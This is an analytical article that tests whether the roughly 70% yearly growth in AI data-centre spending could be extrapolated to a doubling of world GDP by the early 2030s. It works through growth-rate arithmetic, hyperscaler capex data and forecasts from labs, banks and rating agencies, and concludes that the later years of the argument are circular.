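# Can the growth of AI computing spending be extrapolated to a doubling of world GDP by the early 2030s?

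## What is the claim, and how fast would the world economy have to grow?

AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres, and the companies that build those data centres have raised their spending on them by about 70% a year since 2023. Economists call spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment capital expenditure, or capex. People in the industry use "compute" to mean the computing power that this spending buys to train AI models and run them for users. They measure it in operations, chips or, most often, gigawatts of electrical power. Some of them expect the spending to reach several trillion dollars a year within a few years, and some also expect AI to make the world economy grow several times faster than it does now. Together, these expectations suggest that the world's yearly output could double by the early 2030s.

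A doubling of world GDP by this route requires four steps. Spending on AI must keep multiplying, and the money must turn into running compute, with chips, buildings and electricity all in place. The compute must then do work that people value, and that work must be worth enough to double world output. Investment, gigawatts of computing capacity, useful work and total output can grow at different rates, so a growth rate measured for one can't be assumed to hold for the next. For instance, if buyers bid up the price of chips, spending can double while compute rises by much less.

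### Who holds which part of the argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds a version of all four steps, though he does not combine them into one argument. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute that year and that the figure was growing roughly threefold a year. That would mean perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At a cost of $10–15 billion a year for each gigawatt, he calculated spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". He also found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

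Amodei, who has made one of the more aggressive public projections of compute, expected the economy to grow far more slowly, at 10–20% a year (often repeated as 10–15%). He told Patel that he did not believe GDP could grow at anything like the rate of compute. If compute ever became most of what the economy produces, he said, economic growth would limit how fast compute could grow.

Others give higher growth figures. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several of them. It is a short brief on an opinion piece arguing that such growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to factor "economic doublings" into their picture of the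 2030s. OODA Loop reads this as growth of 100% a year, but the quoted words don't specify the time between doublings. Growth of 14.9% a year would also fit, since it doubles the economy twice in ten years.

In a later conversation with Dylan Patel (no relation), founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel called it very likely that the world economy will at some point double every year (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). He added, "This is not happening in five years." His forecast rules out yearly doublings by about 2031 but leaves open a single doubling over five to seven years, which would require much slower growth. He also thought it very plausible that yearly AI capex would approach $10 trillion by the end of 2030, close to a tenth of the world economy, but wondered whether society would allow it.

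Elon Musk has come closest to putting a date on the last step. On 24 December 2025, the news site ForkLog reported, he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which ForkLog took to mean in the United States, and called triple-digit growth "possible in ~5 years". The second forecast depends on "applied intelligence" being a proxy for economic growth, "which it should be". That condition combines the third and fourth steps of the argument, and he offered no support for it in the post. The deadline for the first forecast falls between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in those years.

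Amodei, Douglas and Musk all work for companies that sell AI, which is a reason to ask for the arguments behind their numbers. Most economists expect much less growth. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) compares claims of 7% and of more than 20% growth a year with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the gap exists largely because AI researchers, unlike most economists, anticipate artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task that a person can.

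### What it means for world GDP to double

Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the total value added from producing goods and services in a country or region each year. Counting value added instead of sales avoids counting the flour in a loaf twice, once when the mill sells it and again when the bakery sells the bread. World GDP, or gross world product, is the sum of every country's GDP. It can double because people make twice as many things or, as Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, explains, because they make the same number of things and each is worth twice as much. Growth has always been a mixture of the two, so a world with twice the GDP of 2026 would not need twice as many cars.

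Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so inflation raises it. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. In the IMF figures that DBnomics' *World* series reproduces, nominal world GDP more than doubled between 2001 and 2011, from $33.7 trillion to $73.5 trillion, partly because prices rose and the dollar's exchange rate moved. Only a doubling of real GDP would mean that the world produced twice as much, so growth rates from here on are real unless the text says otherwise.

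Adding up countries' output requires a common currency, and economists usually convert at either market exchange rates or purchasing-power parity (PPP). Market rates are the prices at which currencies trade, while PPP rates are those at which the same basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. Rents and haircuts are cheap in poorer countries, so PPP gives their economies more weight. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP. Chips and gas turbines sell at world prices, so the market-rate total is the better one to compare with AI spending. The IMF raised that total to more than $128 trillion in its October edition, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

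The choice of method also changes the growth rate, since poorer countries tend to grow faster. The IMF's headline rate uses PPP weights, which give those countries a larger share of the world economy. In October, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). In its April tables, the IMF forecast 2.6% for 2026 at market exchange rates. An economy that grows by 3.1% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows by 2.6% doubles in about 27. The podcast Hear This Idea (2024) gives the usual summary that world output has lately doubled every 20 to 25 years.

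To double, the world economy would have to add $128 trillion of yearly output at 2026 prices, nearly four times the roughly $32.6 trillion produced by the United States, the largest economy. The IMF projected in April that world output at market exchange rates would reach $158.4 trillion in 2031, which is 25% above its figure for 2026, without adjusting for inflation.

### The growth rates that a doubling requires

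If output doubles in *n* years at a steady annual growth rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)^*n* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. Doubling 2026 output by 2031 would take five years of growth (2027 to 2031) at 14.9% a year, while doubling it by 2033 would take seven years at 10.4%.

Those figures assume that the acceleration begins in January 2027. If growth is instead an ordinary 3% in both 2027 and 2028, slightly below the IMF's forecast for 2027, output at the end of 2028 will be 6.1% above its 2026 level. To double, it would still have to grow by a factor of 1.885 in the remaining years.

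| Output twice that of 2026 in | Steady growth from 2027 | Growth from 2029, after two years at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 14.9% a year | 23.5% a year |
| 2032 | 12.2% a year | 17.2% a year |
| 2033 | 10.4% a year | 13.5% a year |

If 2029 were a third ordinary year, world GDP would then have to grow 35% a year to double by 2031, or 16% a year to double by 2033. Each slow year raises the required rate because it leaves less time and contributes almost nothing to the doubling.

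Growth of 7% a year, the lowest of the optimistic forecasts, doubles an economy in about ten years, which is too slow for the early 2030s. Within Amodei's range, the result depends on the growth rate and when it begins. At 10% a year from the start of 2027, output takes a little over seven years to double and narrowly misses 2033. At 20%, it takes less than four. If growth speeds up only in 2029, output doubles in 2035 at 10%, in 2033 at 15% and in 2032 at 20%. So even someone who accepts Amodei's forecast has to assume either the upper half of his range or an immediate start to conclude that output will double by the early 2030s. At Aschenbrenner's 30%, output would double in 2031 even after two years of ordinary growth.

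Researchers who study AI and growth call that last rate "explosive growth", their term for world output rising by 30% a year or more. At that pace, output doubles every two to three years. A doubling by 2033 requires much slower growth than this if the acceleration comes soon. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the models that predict explosive growth, though a late start would raise the required rate to the range they predict.

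The world has never grown at even the lowest rate in the table for long. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. The first doubling took a thousand years and the second about six hundred. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, an average growth rate of 4.7% a year. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. People who expect growth to accelerate can point to the fall in doubling times up to 1975, though sceptics can reply that the fall stopped half a century ago. A doubling in five to seven years would be two to three times as fast as the fastest so far. The highest growth in any single year in the IMF's recent figures was 6.5% at market exchange rates, during the 2021 rebound from the pandemic.

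The growth also has to be worldwide, or else extreme in a few places. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. For world output to double by 2033 while every other country kept growing at 3%, the American economy would have to grow by about 23% a year for seven years, to more than four times its present size. If China's growth sped up as well, the two economies would each need to grow by about 17% a year.

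### Countries that have grown this fast

Single countries have come close to these rates, and some have matched them. Japan grew by a little over 9% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. South Korea averaged between 8% and 9% from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s, and China roughly 10% for three decades after its reforms of 1978. In its best stretch, from 2003 to 2007, China averaged nearly 12%. A doubling in seven years is therefore something that a very large economy has done. Five years at 14.9% is beyond anything that these three achieved, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes 30% as unprecedented even for countries in rapid catch-up. (Small states that strike oil are an exception of little use here.)

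Tamay Besiroglu, an economics researcher who considers explosive growth from AI a serious possibility, cites this record in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* as a precedent for very high growth. The comparison is fair up to a point. China built roads, factories, power stations and cities, and retrained its workers, quickly enough to double its output in seven years, which shows that construction and human institutions can keep up with growth of 10% a year.

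But these countries were catching up, which is different from growing at the frontier, economists' term for the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. A country far behind can buy existing machines, copy methods that took others decades to develop, and sell to richer customers abroad. It can also move millions of people from farms to factories, where an extra worker adds much more output. These sources of growth shrink as the gap closes. China grew by 5% in 2025, and the IMF forecasts growth of 4.5% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, partly because of energy prices and uncertainty, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). Countries at the frontier have nobody to copy, and their output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could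 advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

Poorer countries can still catch up, as India is doing with growth of about 7% a year. But the world as a whole has no richer economy to sell to or borrow technology from, and its most productive economies, which make up much of world GDP at market exchange rates, have to invent the new technology they use. For the world to grow as China did, something would have to replace the borrowed technology and the workers who left the farms. Dwarkesh Patel, drawing on work by the researcher Damon Binder, proposes that AI could take the place of those workers, because a workforce of machines might double every year, which a human population cannot do.

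## How fast has spending on AI computing grown?

The spending record behind these forecasts is only about three years long. It comes mostly from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, which report their spending every quarter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capital expenditure (capex) is therefore a good public measure of the AI build-out, although it also includes spending unrelated to AI.

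The investment company Vanguard gives these yearly totals for hyperscalers:

| Year | Capex | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion (estimate) | +87% |

Vanguard lists 2026 as actual spending, but the year was not over, so that figure can only be an estimate.

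The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. These totals grew by 72% a year from 2023 to 2026, but by only 41% a year from 2020 to 2026. The rate from 2023 is higher because the boom began from a dip in spending. In Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the blogger Charles Fitzgerald recalls that Meta and Amazon's cloud division both cut their spending in 2023, and that Google took more than a year after the release of ChatGPT to speed up its building. However, the growth rate has risen every year since 2023, so the series shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

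### Where the figure of 70% a year comes from

The usual growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which Isabel Juniewicz published in February 2026. Companies define capex differently, so she could not simply add up their announced totals. Alphabet and Oracle count only the cash they pay for property and equipment. Microsoft also counts new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. A finance lease is a long rental that accountants treat as a purchase on credit, so the asset's value enters the accounts at the start. For these leases, Meta counts only its repayments.

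Juniewicz therefore used the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. For each of the five companies, she added the cash paid for property and equipment each quarter to the value of new finance leases. She then fitted an exponential curve to the eleven quarters from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports a growth rate of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Rounded to 70%, that means spending doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.7 = 1.31 years, or about 16 months.

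The interval describes how closely data from eleven past quarters fit a curve with constant growth. It isn't a range for future growth, which may not be constant.

The result doesn't depend on how one treats leases. When Epoch AI counted only cash payments and extended the data to the first quarter of 2026, growth was again about 70% a year. Other firms reach similar figures with different lists of companies. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found growth of 72% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, and MTN Consulting, whose list also includes Apple, Alibaba and Tencent, found 65% in 2025.

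The trend also held in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $155.1 billion that quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If spending followed the curve for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about $770 billion.

### The third quarter of 2026

Spending has since risen above Epoch AI's trend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The trend implied a little over $200 billion for that quarter, even with Oracle included.

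The companies have also raised their spending plans during the year. In January, their guidance for 2026 totaled about $640 billion, 54% more than the $416 billion Fitzgerald counted for the same four in 2025. By October, it had reached $720–740 billion, 73–78% more than the 2025 total. Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend substantially more in 2027.

The 84% figure overstates the growth in data-centre spending because Amazon's total includes warehouses, delivery vehicles and a satellite network. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), spent $51.1 billion, or 65% of Amazon's $78.7 billion total for the quarter. (Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%, which does not match his dollar figures.) If only AWS is counted for Amazon, the four companies' spending grew by about 76%.

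Microsoft's accounts err in the other direction. In July 2026, the company extended the estimated life of its data-centre buildings from 15 years to 25. American accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of an asset's useful life. A 15-year lease meets that test for a building expected to last 15 years, but usually not for one expected to last 25. It then becomes an operating lease, which companies record as a running cost and leave out of capex. CFO Dive reported that Microsoft lowered its estimate of 2026 capex from $190 billion to $175 billion for this reason. The size of the investment did not change, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Microsoft cut the estimate again in October, to $170 billion, this time because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

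The effect may already be visible in Microsoft's results. Its capex rose by 30%, from $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $45.2 billion a year later, while finance leases fell from $11.1 billion (Converge Digest) to $7.4 billion (AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*). Excluding these leases, capex grew by 59%. Late deliveries, rather than the new accounting, could explain some of the fall in leases. Epoch AI's measure also leaves out operating leases, so the change will lower that series too.

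More spending may be hidden in this way. At the end of June, Microsoft had signed leases worth $329.1 billion that had not begun, mainly for data centres, according to the newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*. Meta owns only 20% of new data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the buildings once they are ready. Fitzgerald expects the projects to cost $41 billion.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

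Total hyperscaler capex is the broadest figure that people quote as "AI spending". The companies don't disclose how much of it goes to AI, but Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets, mainly processors, gives some indication. These assets made up about half of its capex in the third quarter of 2025 and about three-quarters a year later, so spending on them nearly doubled while total capex rose by 30%. Some of that increase reflects higher memory and storage prices.

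Assuming that everything the hyperscalers spent above their 2022 level went to AI gives a rough estimate of how much faster the AI part of capex could have grown. On Vanguard's figures, this extra spending was $82 billion in 2024, $257 billion in 2025 and $618 billion in 2026, so it tripled and then grew by a factor of 2.4. These growth rates are probably too high, since ordinary cloud services have grown as well. AI sales at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, have grown by about 70% a year since a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even on the higher estimate, growth in AI spending has to slow towards that of total capex as AI takes up more of the budget.

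The research firm Dell'Oro tracks world data-centre capex, which also includes the data centres of smaller cloud companies, governments and other businesses, but leaves out assets such as Amazon's warehouses. It therefore can't replace the hyperscaler total partway through a calculation.

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, and they rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Much of that money pays to use chips that hyperscalers have already bought, so adding it to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same chips twice.

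Epoch AI finds that the number of operations in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The dollar cost of these runs has grown more slowly because newer chips perform more operations per dollar. A single training run is only part of a lab's computing spending, which also covers experiments and the computing needed to answer users.

The growth rates, all from Epoch AI's data, differ accordingly:

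| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capex of five hyperscalers, in dollars | 1.7 times since 2023 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5 times since 2024 |
| OpenAI's data-centre capacity, in gigawatts | 3 times, 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's compute bill, in dollars | 3 times, 2025–2026 (planned) |
| OpenAI's computing power, in operations | 4 times, 2023–2025 |
| Operations in the largest training runs | 5 times since 2020 |

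"Tripling every year" fairly describes OpenAI's power capacity or its compute bill, but not hyperscaler capex. Tripling means growing by 200% a year, and hyperscaler capex has never grown by more than 90% in Vanguard's series. One source of confusion is that the world's total stock of AI computing power did roughly triple in 2025. That stock is measured in operations, which grow faster than spending because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

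Amodei's forecast of 300 gigawatts in 2029 applied threefold yearly growth to the whole industry. That rate matches the record of OpenAI, a leading lab, but the industry has grown considerably more slowly. OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its computing power quadrupled, because its newer chips did more with each watt. If chips elsewhere improved at the same pace, computing power growing 2.5 times a year would require new power capacity to grow about 1.9 times a year.

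### How the labs outgrew the industry

A small group can triple its use of computing while the total less than doubles if it starts with a small share. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on AI computing, of which a few labs account for $20 billion. If total spending grows by 70% a year and the labs' spending triples, the figures develop as follows:

| | World total | The labs | Everyone else |
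|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| After one year | $170 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion |
| After two years | $289 billion | $180 billion | $109 billion |
| After three years | $491 billion | $540 billion | impossible |

In the first year, the labs and everyone else can expand. In the second, the labs take all the growth, so no one else can expand, and in the third the labs would need more than the world total.

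The starting share of 20% is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because buyers need time to install them.

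These numbers are more tentative than most of Epoch AI's data, especially the estimated delay between sale and use. But they fit the general picture that much AI computing happens outside the leading labs. Even counting the labs inside Google and Meta, which may have used another 15% or so, the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the total. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts on Instagram, running freely available models and generating images.

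OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's AI computing power, and their share is probably rising. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each company will have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. If the world's stock triples over the same period, as Epoch AI expected in May, their share will rise by a third, to 20–27%. Some of that increase is only a transfer between labs, since Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

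### Why a rising share stops helping

AI labs can increase their compute use faster than the world's total compute grows only until they are using all of it. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If more labs grow this quickly, they reach the limit sooner. That limit is probably well below 100%, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it for advertising, social media and cloud customers.

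From then on, the labs can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require AI capex to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. In the argument for a doubled world economy, the computing power is what speeds up growth, but the faster growth would also have to come early enough to help pay for the computing power.

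AI progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly. Constant spending would still add new chips to the stock each year, and researchers can make better use of the chips they have.

The labs' spending might instead make total spending grow faster. In the example above, everyone else's spending grew by 37.5% in the first year. If it did so again while the labs' spending tripled, total spending would grow by 95% in the second year instead of 70%, because the labs would account for a larger share of it. The 84% rise in capex in the third quarter of 2026 would fit the start of such an acceleration, but the data on chips do not support it so far. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, with some statistically weak evidence of a further slowdown. Nvidia had barely begun to ship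 its next generation of chips, so the slowdown may be temporary. Prices probably explain part of the difference between growth in spending and growth in computing power. The first-quarter edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* noted that more expensive components were reducing the capacity that each dollar bought.

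## Where does the trend lead if it is extended to 2033?

The largest builders of AI data centres will spend about $0.8 trillion in 2026. Vanguard puts the hyperscalers' total at $777 billion. The rating agency Moody's expects more than $800 billion from the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents out AI chips, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. The projected figure for 2033 depends on the assumed growth rate.

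The table below uses three annual growth rates. Growth of 70% continues the hyperscalers' pace since 2023. Doubling is slightly faster than the 87% growth that Vanguard estimates for 2026. Tripling is the rate Amodei applied to the whole industry's gigawatts. All amounts are in trillions of dollars.

| Year | AI spending at +70% a year | Doubling | Tripling | World investment | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
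| 2026 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32 | 126 |
| 2027 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 33 | 132 |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 35 | 138 |
| 2029 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 36 | 145 |
| 2030 | 6.7 | 12.8 | 65 | 38 | 151 |
| 2031 | 11 | 25.6 | 194 | 40 | 158 |
| 2032 | 19 | 51 | 583 | 41 | 166 |
| 2033 | 33 | 102 | 1,750 | 43 | 174 |

The GDP column uses the IMF's April projections for 2026, 2027 and 2031, at market exchange rates. The other years assume growth of 4.7% a year, the average rate the IMF projects between 2027 and 2031. This rate is higher than the real growth rates given earlier because it includes inflation, as capex figures do. World investment, about a quarter of GDP, covers houses, roads, factories, machines and everything else that people build to last.

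At 70% growth a year, AI spending would reach 1.7% of world GDP in 2028, 4.4% in 2030 and 7% in 2031. By 2033 it would equal 19% of GDP and three-quarters of all investment, leaving a quarter for everything else, including housing, roads and factories. If spending doubled each year, it would exceed all investment in 2032. If it tripled each year, it would exceed all investment in 2030 and world GDP in 2031.

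Amodei estimated that each gigawatt costs $10–15 billion a year, much less than the price of building one. His 300 gigawatts in 2029 would therefore cost $3–4.5 trillion a year, compared with $21.6 trillion in the table's tripling column, whose sums he did not forecast.

Even the slowest of the three paths depends heavily on the data used. Extending Epoch AI's interval of 66% to 78% annual growth to 2033 gives spending of $28 trillion to $45 trillion. If the hyperscalers' growth since 2020, 41% a year, is the better guide, spending reaches only $8.9 trillion, about 5% of world GDP. Choosing 2020 or 2023 as the starting year changes the result almost fourfold.

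### Why the growth has to slow

Let *s* be AI spending's share of world GDP, *g* the yearly growth of that spending and *y* the yearly growth of GDP. After *n* years, the share is

*s*ₙ = *s*₀ × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *y*))^*n*

When *g* is larger than *y*, the share rises every year. It can't rise beyond 100%, because new chips and buildings are part of GDP. A single country can borrow and import from abroad to invest more than it saves, but the world as a whole can't. Spending can therefore grow faster than GDP only until its share reaches its limit.

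The practical limit on AI spending is far below 100% of GDP, since people also need food, health care and places to live. Suppose the limit is 12.5%, which is half of the world's current total investment. AI spending starts at 0.63% of GDP, and if it grows 70% a year, its share of GDP grows by a factor of 1.62 each year. It would reach the limit after a little over six years, in 2032. If spending doubled every year, it would take less than five years, and if it tripled, less than three.

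Nobody knows where the limit is, but its exact position matters little. A limit twice as high, at 25% of GDP, would extend growth of 70% a year by only 17 months. It would extend yearly doubling by 13 months and yearly tripling by eight.

The world could also accommodate this growth by investing more in total. China has invested over 40% of its GDP for most of the past two decades. If the whole world did the same, AI spending could grow at 70% a year until 2033 without reducing other investment much, but households and governments would have to consume far less than they do now.

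Faster economic growth raises the ceiling in dollars, but it does not extend the trend by much. If world GDP in dollars grew by 20% a year from 2027, the top of Amodei's range, it would double by 2030. AI spending growing at 70% a year would then reach 12.5% of GDP after eight and a half years instead of six. That growth could continue indefinitely only if GDP eventually grew by 70% a year as well.

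### The growth that the later years assume

This makes the argument for a doubled economy circular. The prediction of faster GDP growth rests on rising AI spending, but in the later years that spending can stay on trend only if GDP is already growing much faster.

If AI spending grows 70% a year, it will reach $33 trillion in 2033. If it is also limited to 10% of world GDP, that would require a world GDP of about $330 trillion, 2.6 times the 2026 level. Anyone who cites the $33 trillion as a reason to expect output to double is therefore already assuming that output will more than double.

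The argument isn't circular for the years up to 2030. Spending of $6.7 trillion in 2030 would take 18% of the world's investment, an enormous diversion of money and labour, but the economy could still be growing at its usual rate. A non-circular argument would rely only on the roughly $14 trillion that the 70% path gives for 2027 to 2030. It would have to show that the computing power bought with this money speeds up growth before AI spending reaches the limit of what the economy can support. Faster growth would then pay for more spending, which could speed up growth again.

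Such a loop is possible, but the spending record can't show whether it will start, because that depends on how much useful work the computing power does. The loop would also have little time to take effect. If 2030 is the last year of ordinary 3% growth, world output has to grow by 21% a year from 2031 to 2033 to reach twice its 2026 level.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had the same difficulty when Dwarkesh Patel asked him how fast the world's AI capacity could grow. He expected the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. He said it is hard to predict anything beyond four years, because it depends on whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves and whether the world economy is growing at 10% a year. He added that "if you're at 100+ gigawatts a year, you're at absurd GDP growth," but gave no argument that the added capacity would cause that growth.

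His additions also rise by roughly the same amount each year, about 20 gigawatts, so their percentage growth falls from 67% in 2027 to 40% in 2028 and about 35% in 2029. Spending could still grow faster if the price per gigawatt rises.

### From gigawatts to $5–10 trillion a year

Dwarkesh Patel calculated that building 100 gigawatts a year in 2030 would cost $5 trillion a year at current prices. Dylan Patel replied that $40–50 billion per gigawatt covers only the servers and networking equipment. Buildings and power plants are extra, and companies have to start on them well before the chips arrive. If the industry installs 100 gigawatts one year and 150 the next, then in the first year it has to pay for the buildings for those 150 gigawatts and order turbines for the year after that. He estimated that this would raise the total to $7–10 trillion.

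Growth of 70% a year from 2026 gives $6.7 trillion in 2030, within their range of $5–10 trillion. The agreement is somewhat informative because they calculated their figure from gigawatts and prices, without extrapolating the hyperscalers' budgets. But they calculated the cost of a hypothetical build-out of 100 gigawatts a year and left open whether it will happen.

SemiAnalysis's own model forecasts less spending after 2028 than the $10 trillion figure suggests. It projects about $11 trillion of total capex from 2024 to 2029. Dylan Patel put the 2026 portion at a little over $1 trillion, using a broader definition than hyperscaler capex. With that 2026 figure and growth of 70% every year, spending over the same six years would total $11–12 trillion. The model therefore stays close to the trend until 2029, which makes it the highest forecast in this comparison.

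Both men doubted that the build-out would go further. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that if all of it took place in the United States, data centres would take up between a quarter and a third of the present American economy, which made him wonder whether society would allow it. Dylan Patel believes that money flows to its most profitable use, but he expected state restrictions on data centres, delays in releasing new models and rising interest rates to hold construction below what profit alone would justify. He also asked where the cash would come from for even the $3–4 trillion he thought 2028 might require, since the hyperscalers already spend everything they earn.

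### What banks and rating agencies forecast

Most forecasts for 2027 are close to the trend, which gives $1.36 trillion at 70% growth. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts more than $1.3 trillion for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres. JPMorgan expects AI-related capital spending of all kinds to nearly double to $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion from the hyperscalers. Moody's expects more than $1 trillion from the six companies it covers, and Key4biz notes that SpaceX would add to that total. The lowest forecast is from the London research firm Entext, which expects growth of about 25%.

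From 2028, the forecasts fall below the trend. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler capex to grow by about 100% in 2026, 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028, when it would reach $1.4 trillion, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. JPMorgan's strategists predict that at some point in late 2027 or early 2028, the industry's outlook for the next quarter's spending will be "basically flat". They expect spending to total $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which implies almost no growth after 2027.

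Analysts' average forecast for these companies is flatter still. Vanguard reports it as $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. According to NDTV Profit, ICICI Bank Research published nearly identical figures, which grow 11% in 2028, fall 1% in 2029 and rise 3% in 2030.

| Forecast | What it covers | 2027 | 2028 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
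| Trend of 70% a year | Hyperscalers | $1.36 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $6.7 trillion in 2030 |
| JPMorgan, November | All AI-related capex | $1.4 trillion | About the same | $7 trillion in total, 2027–2031 |
| S&P Global Ratings, August | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion | Slower growth | |
| Goldman Sachs, September | Hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | |
| Analyst consensus | Hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion in 2030 |
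| Moody's, November | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | Over $1 trillion | | |

The figure of $1.4 trillion is especially easy to misread because several forecasts give it for different kinds of spending. JPMorgan forecasts $1.4 trillion of total AI-related capex in 2027, while Goldman Sachs's strategists forecast the same amount of hyperscaler capex in 2028. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reported a November forecast by Goldman Sachs of $1.4 trillion for AI-related hardware and intellectual property at the end of 2027. That last figure is an annualised rate, meaning spending over a short period scaled up to a full year, and would equal nearly 4% of the American economy.

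Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) also calculates total spending of $7.6 trillion for 2026 to 2031. The figure shows what follows from a set of assumptions and is not a prediction. The paper takes analysts' estimates of Nvidia's future data-centre sales and assumes that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing equipment. It then works out how many chips those sales represent and how much power the chips would draw, and adds $15 million for each megawatt of data centre and $2,500 for each kilowatt of new generating capacity. Yearly spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or 16% a year. The 70% path gives $26 trillion over the same six years.

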